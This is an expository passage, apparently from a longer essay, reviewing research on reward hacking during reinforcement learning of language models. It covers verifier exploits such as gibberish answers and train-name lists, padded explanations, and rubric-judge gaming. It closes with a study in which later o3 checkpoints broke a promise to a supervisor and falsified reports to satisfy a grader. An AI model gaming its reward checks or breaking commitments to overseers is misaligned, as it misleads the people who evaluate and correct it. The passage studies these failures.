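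Developers also loosened the limits on drift, a history Lambert traces in his lecture. The first RLHF study on language models chose a target KL and adjusted the penalty by up to 2% at every update to stay near it, so runs from different random seeds ended up at similar KL distances. Later recipes mostly used a small fixed penalty. *DeepSeek-R1* set the coefficient at 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. That penalty restrained drift within each 400-step stretch but put no fixed limit on the total drift over all 10,400 steps.

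Many reasoning recipes then dropped the penalty. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, has none. According to Lambert, the 2026 recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3 also have none, and GLM-5's developers removed it to speed up improvement. His group tested a small penalty while training TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal. The penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe left it out. Recipes for agents now tend to limit how far the policy can move from the version that generated the current rollouts, which keeps training stable but does not keep the policy close to its starting point.

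Another limit, clipping, restricts how much a single update can raise or lower a token's probability. Standard settings stop rewarding an increase beyond about 20%, while DAPO allows 28%. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, found that the looser setting left the trained model less certain of its next token, while the standard setting was accompanied by the usual collapse in variety. DAPO's change therefore loosens a limit on each update and also preserves some exploration.

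### How far RLVR actually moves a model

Measured by KL divergence, RLVR does not clearly involve more optimization than training on a graded score. A pass-or-fail reward provides no further training signal once every response passes. R1-Zero began with 15.6% accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems. If a model solves a problem 15.6% of the time, passing every time requires a KL divergence of only $\log(1/0.156)$, about 1.9 nats. A graded score can often be raised slightly by moving further from the starting model, and Gao and colleagues reached about 10 nats with best-of-n alone.

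Reinforcement learning seems to stay fairly close to the smallest change in the policy needed to raise reward, though nothing forces it to. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small model on maths, science questions and tool use with GRPO, a binary reward and no KL penalty. The model reached high accuracy with much smaller shifts in KL than under supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. They attribute this to reinforcement learning reweighting responses the model already produces. RLHF does that too, so the result doesn't show that RLVR moves a model less than RLHF.

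*Sparse but Critical* compared the next-token distributions of a 32-billion-parameter model before and after RLVR. The distributions were almost identical at more than 83% of positions under DAPO and more than 98% under SimpleRL, a more constrained recipe. Swapping a small fraction of the trained model's token choices into the base model's answers recovered the gain in accuracy.

Sparse changes can still add up to a large distance. In a 10,000-token response, 17% of positions is 1,700 tokens, and if each contributed just 0.01 nats, the total would be 17 nats, more than is needed to reach a one-in-a-million exploit. The study used a different divergence, which cannot exceed log 2 at any position, so its figures can't be converted into a total KL. Lambert's lecture includes a KL curve from a GRPO run of about a million rollouts without a penalty, in which the distance rises and then fluctuates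 while the reward keeps climbing. None of these studies measures RLHF and RLVR on the same model and tasks, which a fair comparison of distance would require.

The case that reasoning-era training optimizes more strongly therefore rests on its rollouts, updates and compute. Those are the quantities that matter for discovering ways to game the reward, so the optimization explanation can still hold, but only as the narrower claim that this training searches more and reinforces for longer. Such training need not move the policy further from its starting point.

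### The selection argument

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero used no neural reward models for final answers or reasoning steps because the team had found such models susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining them would also have taken a lot of computation and complicated the pipeline.

When DeepSeek did use a preference reward, for the later R1 model, it tried to limit known biases. The team matched the lengths of preferred and rejected answers across the training data and averaged four judgments of each pair, with the order shuffled. Reward hacking still occurred. This is one of the clearest published cases of a learned reward failing in a reasoning pipeline, but it cannot be classed as soft or hard because DeepSeek's report gives no examples of the responses.

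If developers stop using a learned signal once it starts to break, they will mostly see the failures that appear first. Flattery and long answers are common in the starting model, easy to amplify and easy to notice. A developer who sees them stops the run or tightens the KL penalty, which Gao and colleagues found affected the true objective in their experiments much as early stopping would. Either way, the model doesn't get enough rollouts to find rare exploits. Flattery doesn't affect the score from an answer-matching check, so developers get no such early warning and the run continues until the model finds a rarer exploit. The recorded gaming of learned signals would then look soft even if those signals had just as many exploits as programmatic ones.

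This would explain the familiar pattern even if programmatic checks were no easier to exploit. The type of signal would still matter, because developers choose how long to train based on it. A company that replaced a preference model with unit tests and then trained 20 times longer might well see more hard gaming as a result of the switch. Under this explanation, though, the switch would not have the same effect if the amount of training were held constant.

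The record for programmatic signals is also selective, because developers repair loopholes when they find them. Deng and colleagues cite a 2026 report in which Anthropic said new hacks had begun to appear faster than it could filter or fix them. Published cases therefore probably understate how often models trained on programmatic signals find exploits, which makes the two records even harder to compare.

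The selection argument assumes that a learned signal would eventually produce hard gaming if training continued, but it might not. Some signals may have no exploit that scores higher than a well-written, flattering answer, in which case more rollouts would only produce more flattery. Early soft gaming could also keep the policy from learning an exploit later. Once most rollouts are long and flattering, an exploit has to beat a higher group average to be reinforced, and by then the policy may have stopped producing it.

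In four experiments by Lyu and colleagues on competing exploits of language-model judges, the first exploit to take hold was not the one the judge accepted most readily. In three, the more readily accepted exploit took over within 300 steps. In the fourth, it had already disappeared from the policy's outputs, and the first exploit remained. The researchers had planted only hard exploits, so the experiments cannot show how often flattery would give way to a hard exploit. They do suggest that a rarer exploit's chance of taking over depends on whether it survives long enough for training to reward it.

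## Experiments that hold training fixed and change the signal

Five studies from 2025 and 2026 kept the training recipe fixed and changed the reward, so they bear directly on the signal explanation. Two compared programmatic checks with learned components. Of the other three, one compared two programmatic checks, one compared two learned judges, and one compared a preference model with and without a correction for length.

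### Rules and learned verifiers on the same maths problems

Rule-based maths verifiers often reject a correct answer because its form is unfamiliar, such as 45° where the reference answer is π/4. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular verifiers on responses from a strong reasoning model. Over 99% of the answers that passed were correct, but the verifiers rejected about 14% of the correct answers on average. A language model can recognise many of these equivalent forms, so the researchers built a hybrid in which a language model re-examines only the answers that the rules reject. The language model can therefore only add acceptances, and any response that tricks it into accepting a wrong answer earns the full reward.

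The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with no earlier reinforcement learning, using GRPO without a KL penalty. Each batch had 1,024 prompts and eight rollouts per prompt. Only the verifier differed between runs. To check whether the reward still reflected correctness, they had GPT-4o grade responses to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint. They had first confirmed that its grades nearly always matched those of human graders.

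With rules alone, the training reward stayed close to GPT-4o's verdicts, and the best checkpoint averaged 55.0 on six maths benchmarks. Adding an off-the-shelf language model with 1.5 billion parameters as a verifier raised the average to 57.3, again with no sign of gaming. The researchers then fine-tuned this verifier on about 20,000 examples of correct grading. On the answers that the rules had rejected, its precision (the share of its acceptances that were right) rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and its recall (the share of correct answers it accepted) rose from 0.49 to 0.62. But after about 450 iterations of training against it, the reward surged while accuracy as judged by GPT-4o fell steeply. The policy had started to answer with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long gibberish, and the verifier marked these answers correct.

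This is hard gaming of a learned signal, and it took heavy training to produce. A developer who stopped at 400 iterations would have reported that the learned verifier worked well. If every iteration used a full batch, 450 iterations come to about 3.7 million rollouts. That is roughly 18 times as many as DeepSeek's R1 had under its preference reward, and about 70% of the 5.3 million R1-Zero had under rule-based rewards. The run belongs in the top-right cell of the table of explanations, where the familiar evidence offers almost no examples.

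The same verifier also failed on two other datasets. The reward diverged from GPT-4o's verdicts at about step 400 on Skywork-OR1, which also contains maths problems, and at about step 200 on WebInstruct-Verified, which covers subjects such as physics and finance. The model trained on WebInstruct-Verified with this verifier scored 35.9 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, compared with 41.4 for the model trained on rules and 36.4 for the base model. The earlier divergence on WebInstruct-Verified may have to do with how often the learned verifier determined the reward, since the rules recognised only 47% of correct answers in that dataset.

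These results are the opposite of what the signal explanation predicts. They fit better with the common view that trained reward models are the reward source most susceptible to hacking, which appears in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), an overview of training methods. The rules did make errors, but nearly all were rejections of correct answers, whereas gaming requires accepting wrong answers, according to the theory in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*.

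Not every learned verifier failed, though. The researchers also trained against xVerify-3B-Ia, a discriminative verifier, which outputs a verdict without writing out any reasoning. The verifier's reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's verdicts, and the policy's accuracy on AIME 2024 was still at its highest at step 550, well after the fine-tuned verifier had failed. Huang and colleagues suggest that a generative verifier, which reasons in text before it decides, is easier for the policy to exploit because words in the answer can steer that reasoning.

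One experiment tested a range of verifiers on 13 types of trick answer. The fine-tuned verifier accepted 29.5% of answers that were just empty symbols and 35.0% of those that opened with a phrase claiming to be correct. xVerify-3B-Ia accepted 0.2% of each.

The result for the off-the-shelf verifier is harder to explain. It accepted 23.6% of the empty symbols, not much less than after fine-tuning, yet the policy never exploited this flaw in training. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policies were too weak to find it, but the same base model found a similar flaw in the fine-tuned verifier. Lyu and colleagues' measure of exposure doesn't explain the difference either, because the two acceptance rates are so close. The researchers also gave the fine-tuned verifier the original question along with the two answers, but gave the off-the-shelf one only the answers, so fine-tuning wasn't the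 only difference between them. A trick that works in a test may therefore still go unused in training, but the reasons aren't clear from this study.

### Two programmatic checks, one with a gap

Rule-based checks work unusually well for maths answers because few wrong answers can match the reference. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied a task where a programmatic check has an obvious gap. The model reads a description of some trains and their cars, with each train labelled eastbound or westbound, and must write a short logical rule that explains the labels. A correct answer might be "A train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The usual check runs the answer as a program and confirms that it labels every train correctly. But an answer that just lists the eastbound trains by name also passes, although it contains no rule.

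The second check closes this gap by giving every train and car a new name before it runs the answer, while keeping all their attributes, such as colour and length. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list fails because it refers to names that no longer exist.

Both checks are programmatic, so swapping one for the other holds the type of signal fixed as well as the training. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO, an open reasoning model, for about 500 steps each, one against each check. The copy trained against the renaming check scored about the same with and without renaming throughout. For the copy trained against the ordinary check, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The score without renaming then kept climbing while the score with renaming levelled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points out of a possible 10.

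The ordinary check clearly caused hard gaming, as expected of a programmatic check under the signal explanation. But the other check was just as programmatic and caused almost none. The checks differed in whether a list could pass. After only 200 steps of training, the faulty check would have looked safe. The researchers trained only one copy per check, at one model size, so the exact timing and the size of the gap could easily differ in another run.

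They also gave 1,000 of these puzzles to released models and counted the answers that passed the ordinary check but failed after renaming. GPT-5 produced 4 of these shortcuts and the much smaller GPT-5-nano produced 368. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models, none of which had been trained with RLVR as far as the researchers could tell, produced none. The researchers conclude that the behaviour is specific to models trained with RLVR.

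That claim is stronger than their own counts support. The 7B and 32B versions of Olmo 3 were also trained with RLVR and produced no shortcuts, while Olmo 3.1 32B, which was trained with it for longer, produced 13. RLVR therefore doesn't always lead to shortcuts, even on puzzles that allow them. Released models also differ in size, data and how long they reason, and the researchers had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, so the controlled pair of runs is much better evidence.

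A comparison within one model avoids some of these problems. GPT-5-mini has a setting for how much it reasons before answering. Helff and colleagues report 0, 32 and 84 shortcuts at low, medium and high effort (their counts by difficulty add up to 83 at high effort). The training was the same at all three settings, so the difference came from the extra reasoning. They suggest that some of this reasoning goes into finding shortcuts. Some also went into finding real rules, since accuracy on the hardest puzzles rose from 8% to 23% and then 44%.

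At low effort, GPT-5-mini failed 92% of the hardest puzzles and never produced a list of trains that passed, even though listing the trains takes little thought. Some of the shortcuts at higher effort were quite elaborate. GPT-5, for instance, wrote an answer that was phrased as a general rule but whose conditions just named particular cars, one after another. This resembles the exploration part of the optimization explanation, in that more search finds more exploits, although here the search happened while the model was answering and not during training.

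### Grading explanations against an exact score

In most studies of reward gaming, researchers have to estimate the true objective with a stronger judge or more tests. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, a November 2026 paper by Arunkumar V and colleagues, uses a task where a program can compute the true objective exactly. A set of rules allows or blocks an action an AI agent requests, based on ten features such as the user's role and where the data would go. The model being trained is given the case, the rules and the decision, and writes two to four sentences explaining why the rules led to that decision. The ten features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can work out exactly which features mattered in each case.

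The exact reward combines two quantities. Precision $P$ is the share of the features cited in the explanation that mattered. Recall $R$ is how much of a smallest sufficient set of features the explanation cites. Apart from deductions for excessive length or for naming the wrong decision, the reward is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The researchers then made several faulty versions of this reward. One of them, the sufficiency check, tests only whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision. Suppose three features settle a case. An explanation that cites two of them has a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3, so its true score is 0.8. An explanation that cites all three plus five irrelevant ones has a precision of 3/8 and a recall of 1, so its true score is 0.55. The sufficiency check gives the padded explanation full marks and the better one only partial credit.

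Selection error measures how often a verifier gets such a comparison wrong. Take pairs of texts $a$ and $b$ where the true score of $a$ is lower. If $V$ is the verifier's score, the selection error is

$$s = \Pr\big(V(a) > V(b)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr\big(V(a) = V(b)\big)$$

A perfect verifier has a selection error of 0, and one that can't tell good from bad has 0.5. Under GRPO, a verifier that scores everything too high or too low by the same amount does no harm, but one that ranks responses in the wrong order can reinforce the worse response. The researchers also recorded whether a verifier's average score was above the truth (optimistic) or below it (pessimistic). They took both measurements on prepared texts before training. On cases like those used in training, the sufficiency check was optimistic, with a selection error of 0.21.

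The policy was Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. Every run lasted 150 steps and started from the same fine-tuned version, which had a true score of 0.731 on rule sets kept out of training. Training on the exact reward raised the true score to 0.871, averaged over two runs. Training on the sufficiency check lowered it to 0.667 in one run, where the score on the check was 0.940, and to 0.639 in a second run. The explanations came to include many irrelevant features. The average number cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other, although the explanations became slightly shorter.

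This is closer to soft gaming than to hard, because the padded explanations are still attempts to justify the right decision and cite features that matter along with others that don't. But the grader was a deterministic program. Another faulty reward, which measured recall and ignored precision, had the same effect. It ended at 0.974, when the true score was 0.692.

One bad verifier did not lead to gaming. It checked only that the explanation named the right decision, and its selection error of 0.45 was close to chance. Nearly every rollout passed, so the model got no update in 137 of the 150 steps. The model had no particular exploit to learn, and its true score fell slightly, to 0.714.

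Random errors also behaved differently. When the researchers made the verifier misread each feature 15% of the time, the selection error was 0.19, nearly the same as for the sufficiency check, and the true score ended almost as low, at 0.678. But the reported score was even lower than the true one, so nobody would have mistaken the run for a success. The model didn't start padding, and the true score was low only because the random errors wasted part of the training signal.

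The researchers summarise the harm as

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

where damage is the true score lost compared with training on the exact reward, and $u$ is the share of steps that produced an update. The slope $\beta$ was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. In raw terms, the sufficiency check and the 15% noise did about equal damage. The difference in slope arises because the sufficiency check did it with only 55% to 66% as many updates.

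One of the faulty versions was partly learned. Claude Haiku, a small language model from Anthropic, replaced the code that picks out the features an explanation cites, while the scoring formula stayed the same. At the start of training, this judge gave explanations an average score of 0.884, against a true average of 0.731, and the researchers informally expected gaming. But on the prepared texts its selection error was only 0.09, and it was slightly pessimistic, which suggested little harm. The true score ended at 0.865, level with the exact reward. This was a single run, and the judge had a narrow job. The policy could have fooled it only by getting it to list features that an explanation didn't cite. The result therefore shows that a learned component can be safe in a small role, but doesn't show that judges are safe as graders.

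Much of this held up when the researchers rewrote the training code in different software and repeated the experiment with two base models and eight configurations. The sufficiency check lowered the true score in all ten new runs, by more than two standard errors in seven. Optimistic verifiers again did more damage for a given amount of error. The ratio of the two slopes was 2.3 in the original runs and 3.2 in the new ones, but it had an interval from 1.0 to 10.5, so its size is very uncertain.

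The amount of damage from the sufficiency check did not replicate, falling from 0.218 in the original experiment to between 0.017 and 0.096 in the new runs. The researchers varied the number of trained parameters and the model's numerical precision, but neither change explained the difference. A later attempt to train on real access policies didn't help, because the task was so easy that the rollouts in most groups tied.

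One of these follow-ups bears on the optimization explanation. With Phi-3.5-mini as the policy, the sufficiency check did no clear damage in 150 steps or in 300, although the model kept citing more features in the longer run. When training started from a better-trained version of Phi, the check did cause damage, with a loss of 0.087 in the usual 150 steps. The researchers conclude that a model needs a certain competence before this kind of gaming hurts it. Capability, one of the confounds in the historical record, mattered more here than doubling the length of training, though 300 steps is still very short.

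### Learned judges and soft gaming

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared two learned judges. Each medical or science question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as facts the answer should mention. The judge decided which criteria the answer met, and the reward was those criteria's share of the total weight. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, changing only the judge between runs in each subject. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria in both subjects. Both judges gave undeserved credit more often than they withheld deserved credit.

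The researchers calculated what share of the criteria that the policy's judge marked as newly satisfied since the previous checkpoint were rejected by all three panel members. Under the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Results were similar on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

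To find out how the judges had failed, the researchers classified 53,447 cases of undeserved credit. In about a third, the criterion required several things and the response supplied only some of them. In another third, the judge credited something the response didn't state. In the rest, the judge accepted a related idea or a general mention of the topic in place of the specific point. These are all cases of soft gaming. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. More optimization produced more soft gaming in these runs and did not turn it into hard gaming, at least over five passes through the data.

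A stronger judge also couldn't fix flaws in the rubrics themselves. When the panel graded answers to the medical questions with the rubrics, it preferred the policy trained with the strong judge to the original model on 85.8% of prompts. When it graded without the rubrics, it preferred the original model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, and under 9% penalised errors or unwanted content, so the policy could score higher by adding material. Mahmoud and colleagues did not repeat runs with different random seeds, though they found the same growth in undeserved credit with 14B and 32B policies trained with the weak judge.

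Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, used a preference model, as in RLHF, but trained with GRPO. The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and each run lasted 600 steps. To correct for the usual bias toward length, the researchers subtracted a penalty for each token:

$$r = r_{\text{pref}} - \lambda\,\frac{n_{\text{tokens}}}{100}$$

They tried $\lambda$ at 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each. As the penalty rose to 8, the average response shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's expressed confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Its confidence also became a worse guide to whether an answer was right. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy both stayed about where they were before training, so the penalty caused the change.

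Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Preference models reward several features that tend to occur together, so when one is suppressed, the policy can still increase its reward through the others. Hedging takes words, so a length penalty discourages it, and the preference model scores the resulting answers as more confident. Some of the lost accuracy might also come from shorter answers leaving less room to work through a problem. Either way, this is soft gaming of a learned signal under a reasoning-era algorithm.

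The algorithm alone therefore doesn't produce hard gaming. But this run had a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.02, while Huang and colleagues used none in the run that ended in single braces. The researchers also weren't looking for rare exploits. A longer run without the penalty might have produced hard gaming.

### Which flaw, and for how long

Across the five studies, both types of signal led to hard gaming, to soft gaming and to hardly any gaming at all.

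| Reward | Type | Main flaw | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths rules (Huang and colleagues) | Programmatic | Rejects some correct answers | No gaming seen |
| Fine-tuned generative verifier (Huang and colleagues) | Learned | Accepts symbols and gibberish | Hard gaming after about 450 iterations |
| Discriminative verifier (Huang and colleagues) | Learned | Little found in tests | No gaming seen in 550 steps |
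| Ordinary train check (Helff and colleagues) | Programmatic | Accepts lists of trains | Hard gaming after about 250 steps |
| Train check with renaming (Helff and colleagues) | Programmatic | None known | Almost no gaming in 500 steps |
| Sufficiency check (*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*) | Programmatic | Ignores irrelevant features | Soft gaming within 150 steps |
| Haiku reading the citations (*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*) | Partly learned | Slightly too strict | No gaming seen in 150 steps |
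| Weak rubric judge (Mahmoud and colleagues) | Learned | Accepts partial or vague answers | Soft gaming that grew |
| Preference model with length penalty (Lamparth and colleagues) | Learned | Over-rewards confidence | Soft gaming |

The specific flaw in a verifier predicts these outcomes better than whether the verifier is learned. The policy usually came to give an empty or trivial answer when one could earn full marks, and when the grader over-rewarded something that ordinary answers already contain, the policy produced more of it. The type of signal may still affect which flaws are likely, since a rule that compares two numbers can't over-reward flattery, and it is hard to imagine a preference model with the exact gap in the train check. But that is a weaker claim than the signal explanation makes, and a developer would do better to look for the flaw than to rely on the type of signal.

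How widely a flaw applies also seems to matter. *Wrong the Same Way* kept the rate of wrongly accepted answers fixed and varied how many prompts shared the same accepted wrong answer. Hacking increased as more prompts shared it in all three training set-ups, although the learning rate affected whether hacking grew or shrank overall. The effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model, so it must have come from updates on one prompt carrying over to others. An opening brace is an extreme case of a shared wrong answer, since the policy can answer any problem with that character.

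Developers can't easily find such flaws by measuring a verifier's accuracy. Fine-tuning made Huang and colleagues' verifier more accurate on ordinary answers but easier to fool with strange ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can always show whether a correction has removed a bias or moved it elsewhere, even if the true reward of every response in the set is known. The measurements in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* predicted which verifiers the policy would game, but the prepared texts included explanations padded with every feature, the trick the policy later used. If nobody had thought to include those explanations, the sufficiency check would have looked much better.

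The flaw doesn't explain everything, because the runs also differed enormously in length. The Haiku judge, which did no harm, was used for 150 steps of eight rollouts each, or 1,200 rollouts in total, while the fine-tuned verifier failed at about 450 iterations, or about 3.7 million rollouts. An exploit that the starting model produced once in 10,000 responses would have had only about an 11% chance of appearing even once in the judge's run. Exploits in Lyu and colleagues' main runs were rewarded at least 234 times before they took hold, which in a run of 1,200 rollouts would mean a reward in about one rollout in five. Padding could be rewarded that often, because the model was already citing irrelevant features before training, but a strange string of symbols almost certainly couldn't.

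The Haiku judge may have been harmless only because the training run against it was so short. This is an inference from two studies that also differ in their tasks, their models and the role of the learned component, and the researchers did not train against the Haiku judge for longer. Run length can't be the whole explanation, since the discriminative verifier lasted 550 steps under the recipe that broke the fine-tuned verifier.

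## Experiments that hold the signal fixed and change the optimization

Training harder on a fixed reward could turn soft gaming into hard gaming, or it could produce more soft gaming. Researchers have varied how strongly they optimize fixed rewards for years, but most measured how much harm the gaming did and not what form it took.

### True reward against distance

The classic measurement comes from Gao and colleagues. Human judgments of so many responses would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human raters. The researchers used this "gold" model's choices between pairs of responses to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked its gold score. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed one curve under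 best-of-n sampling and another under reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two. Roughly, $\alpha$ governs the early gains and $\beta$ the later losses. Setting the slope to zero gives the distance at which true reward peaks:

$$d^*_{\text{bon}} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad d^*_{\text{RL}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

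Beyond the peak, the gold score falls while the proxy score keeps rising. Best-of-n loses its entire gain at twice the peak distance, and reinforcement learning at about 2.7 times. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, best-of-n peaks at $d = 2.5$ (6.25 nats) and its gain falls to zero at $d = 5$ (25 nats). Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from results with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it successfully predicted results with up to 60,000.

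The curves don't distinguish soft gaming from hard gaming. If the average gold score drops by 0.1, every response could have become slightly worse because the model pads its answers, which would be soft gaming. Or 5% of responses could have become gibberish that the proxy scores highly but the gold model scores 2 points lower, while the rest stayed the same, which would be hard gaming. The gold model is also a learned model, and the proxies were trained on its labels, so a bad response that both score highly would count as a real improvement.

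There is one clue about what happens past the peak. The mildest form of over-optimization occurs when the proxy equals the true reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, so that picking high scores partly means picking lucky ones. If both are normally distributed, a response with proxy score $\hat{x}$ has an expected true reward of

$$\mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat{x} - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

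If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in the proxy score is a gain in true reward. True reward would then rise more slowly than the proxy but never fall. In the experiments it did fall, so the noise must have been of a different kind than this calculation assumes, or the policy had found responses that the proxy scored incorrectly for some other reason. Those responses could have been flattering essays or strings of symbols.

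How far a developer can push a learned reward before this happens depends partly on the data behind it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proved that a policy with a budget of $K$ nats, guided by $M$ comparisons, can gain at most

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true reward among responses and $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The formula treats optimization as picking the best of many random draws. The best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the average, and a budget of $K$ nats is enough to pick from roughly $e^K$ draws. But $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses, and a policy can't choose well among responses that aren't in the data.

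With 300,000 comparisons, the most used in the experiments, and $p$ at 1%, the data can support about 8.7 nats. Doubling the data adds only about 0.7 nats. The square-root-of-logarithm shape closely fitted the results from experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

This is a good reason to stop early when training on a learned reward, as developers mostly did in the RLHF years. But the theory doesn't describe what a policy does if training continues past the limit. The theory represents responses only by how good they are, so it doesn't distinguish a padded answer from an opening brace.

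### Sudden shifts in simulated agents

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied the behaviour of agents trained in four simulations (road traffic, an epidemic, blood-sugar control and the Atari game Riverraid) with nine flawed rewards, all of them programmatic formulas. They kept each reward fixed and made the agent's neural network about 100 to 10,000 times larger.

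In one traffic simulation, the agent drives a car that has to merge onto a highway. The true objective includes short commutes, but the reward measures average speed. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped on the ramp and stayed there. Average speed rose because the many cars on the highway no longer had to slow down, but cars stuck on the ramp never finished their commutes. Pan and colleagues use the term "phase transition" for this kind of change, where the true reward drops sharply at a certain network size with little warning.

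With the same programmatic signal, a weak agent therefore drove normally and a stronger one engaged in hard gaming, roughly as the optimization explanation predicts. The change was less blatant in the epidemic simulation, where the reward did not account for political backlash against restrictions. Agents with larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before the public could see signs of infection, which kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. This still looks like an attempt at the task, but one that leaves out the political backlash.

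The type of flaw also mattered. True reward fell as the agent's network grew under five of the nine rewards, suddenly in four cases. It fell under only one of the four rewards that covered the right goals but weighted them wrongly, compared with four of the five that measured a different quantity or only part of the road network. These numbers are small, but they suggest that greater capability makes an agent behave much worse only with some types of flaw.

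The researchers also varied the number of training steps, which is a different change from enlarging the network. In Riverraid, proxy and true reward first rose together, and then true reward fell, much as in Gao and colleagues' curves. The clearest exploit came from a different Riverraid reward, for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Some agents used a bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level while the simulation keeps running, so they survived without playing. Larger networks generally improved the true score under that reward, so network size alone does not explain the exploit.

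Gao and colleagues didn't find a size effect in their language models either. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its best gold score at almost the same KL as one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. They tried only these two sizes, and a fivefold difference may have been too small for a jump like those in the simulations to appear.

### Reward-seeking during o3's training

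*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether training increased a model's reward-seeking, defined as how much its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The researchers, who work at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, studied four checkpoints from a single large training run. OpenAI used the run to make o3 more capable, and it included no safety training.

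Reward-seeking is hard to see in ordinary use, because a model that writes good code for the user and one that writes it for the grader may produce the same code. So the researchers changed the models' beliefs. They took a neutral point of style, such as whether a Python program builds a list with a for-loop or with a compact expression called a list comprehension. They then generated thousands of fictional memos, articles and style guides in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and fine-tuned a copy of the checkpoint on them. A second copy learned the reverse. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the shares of programs with comprehensions in the first and second copies, the measure is

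$$\Delta = \log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive value means the model follows the grader's preference over the user's. The documents had to give the two opposing preferences because, in early trials where they described only one party's preference, models tended to infer that everyone else shared it.

The researchers repeated this for three points of style and every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, EU law. That took 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the preference for the grader over each of the other three grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest. The gaps within pairs that excluded the grader changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints were not just more responsive to documents in general. The growth was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other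 two.

A second, higher-stakes experiment required the model to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, then gave it a task it could complete only by breaking that promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, while the other described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished.

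| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when documents said the grader rewards task completion | Broke its promise when documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In a similar test, where the model could falsify a regulatory report, the gap was also small early and large late.

This is some of the best evidence that more training on a realistic mix of rewards changes how a model responds to its grader. The researchers checked whether better absorption of the documents or longer reasoning could explain the later checkpoint's behavior, and concluded that neither does. But they studied only one run of one model, and they don't report the mix of reward signals, which may have shifted during training. The later checkpoint was also more capable, as well as more heavily trained.

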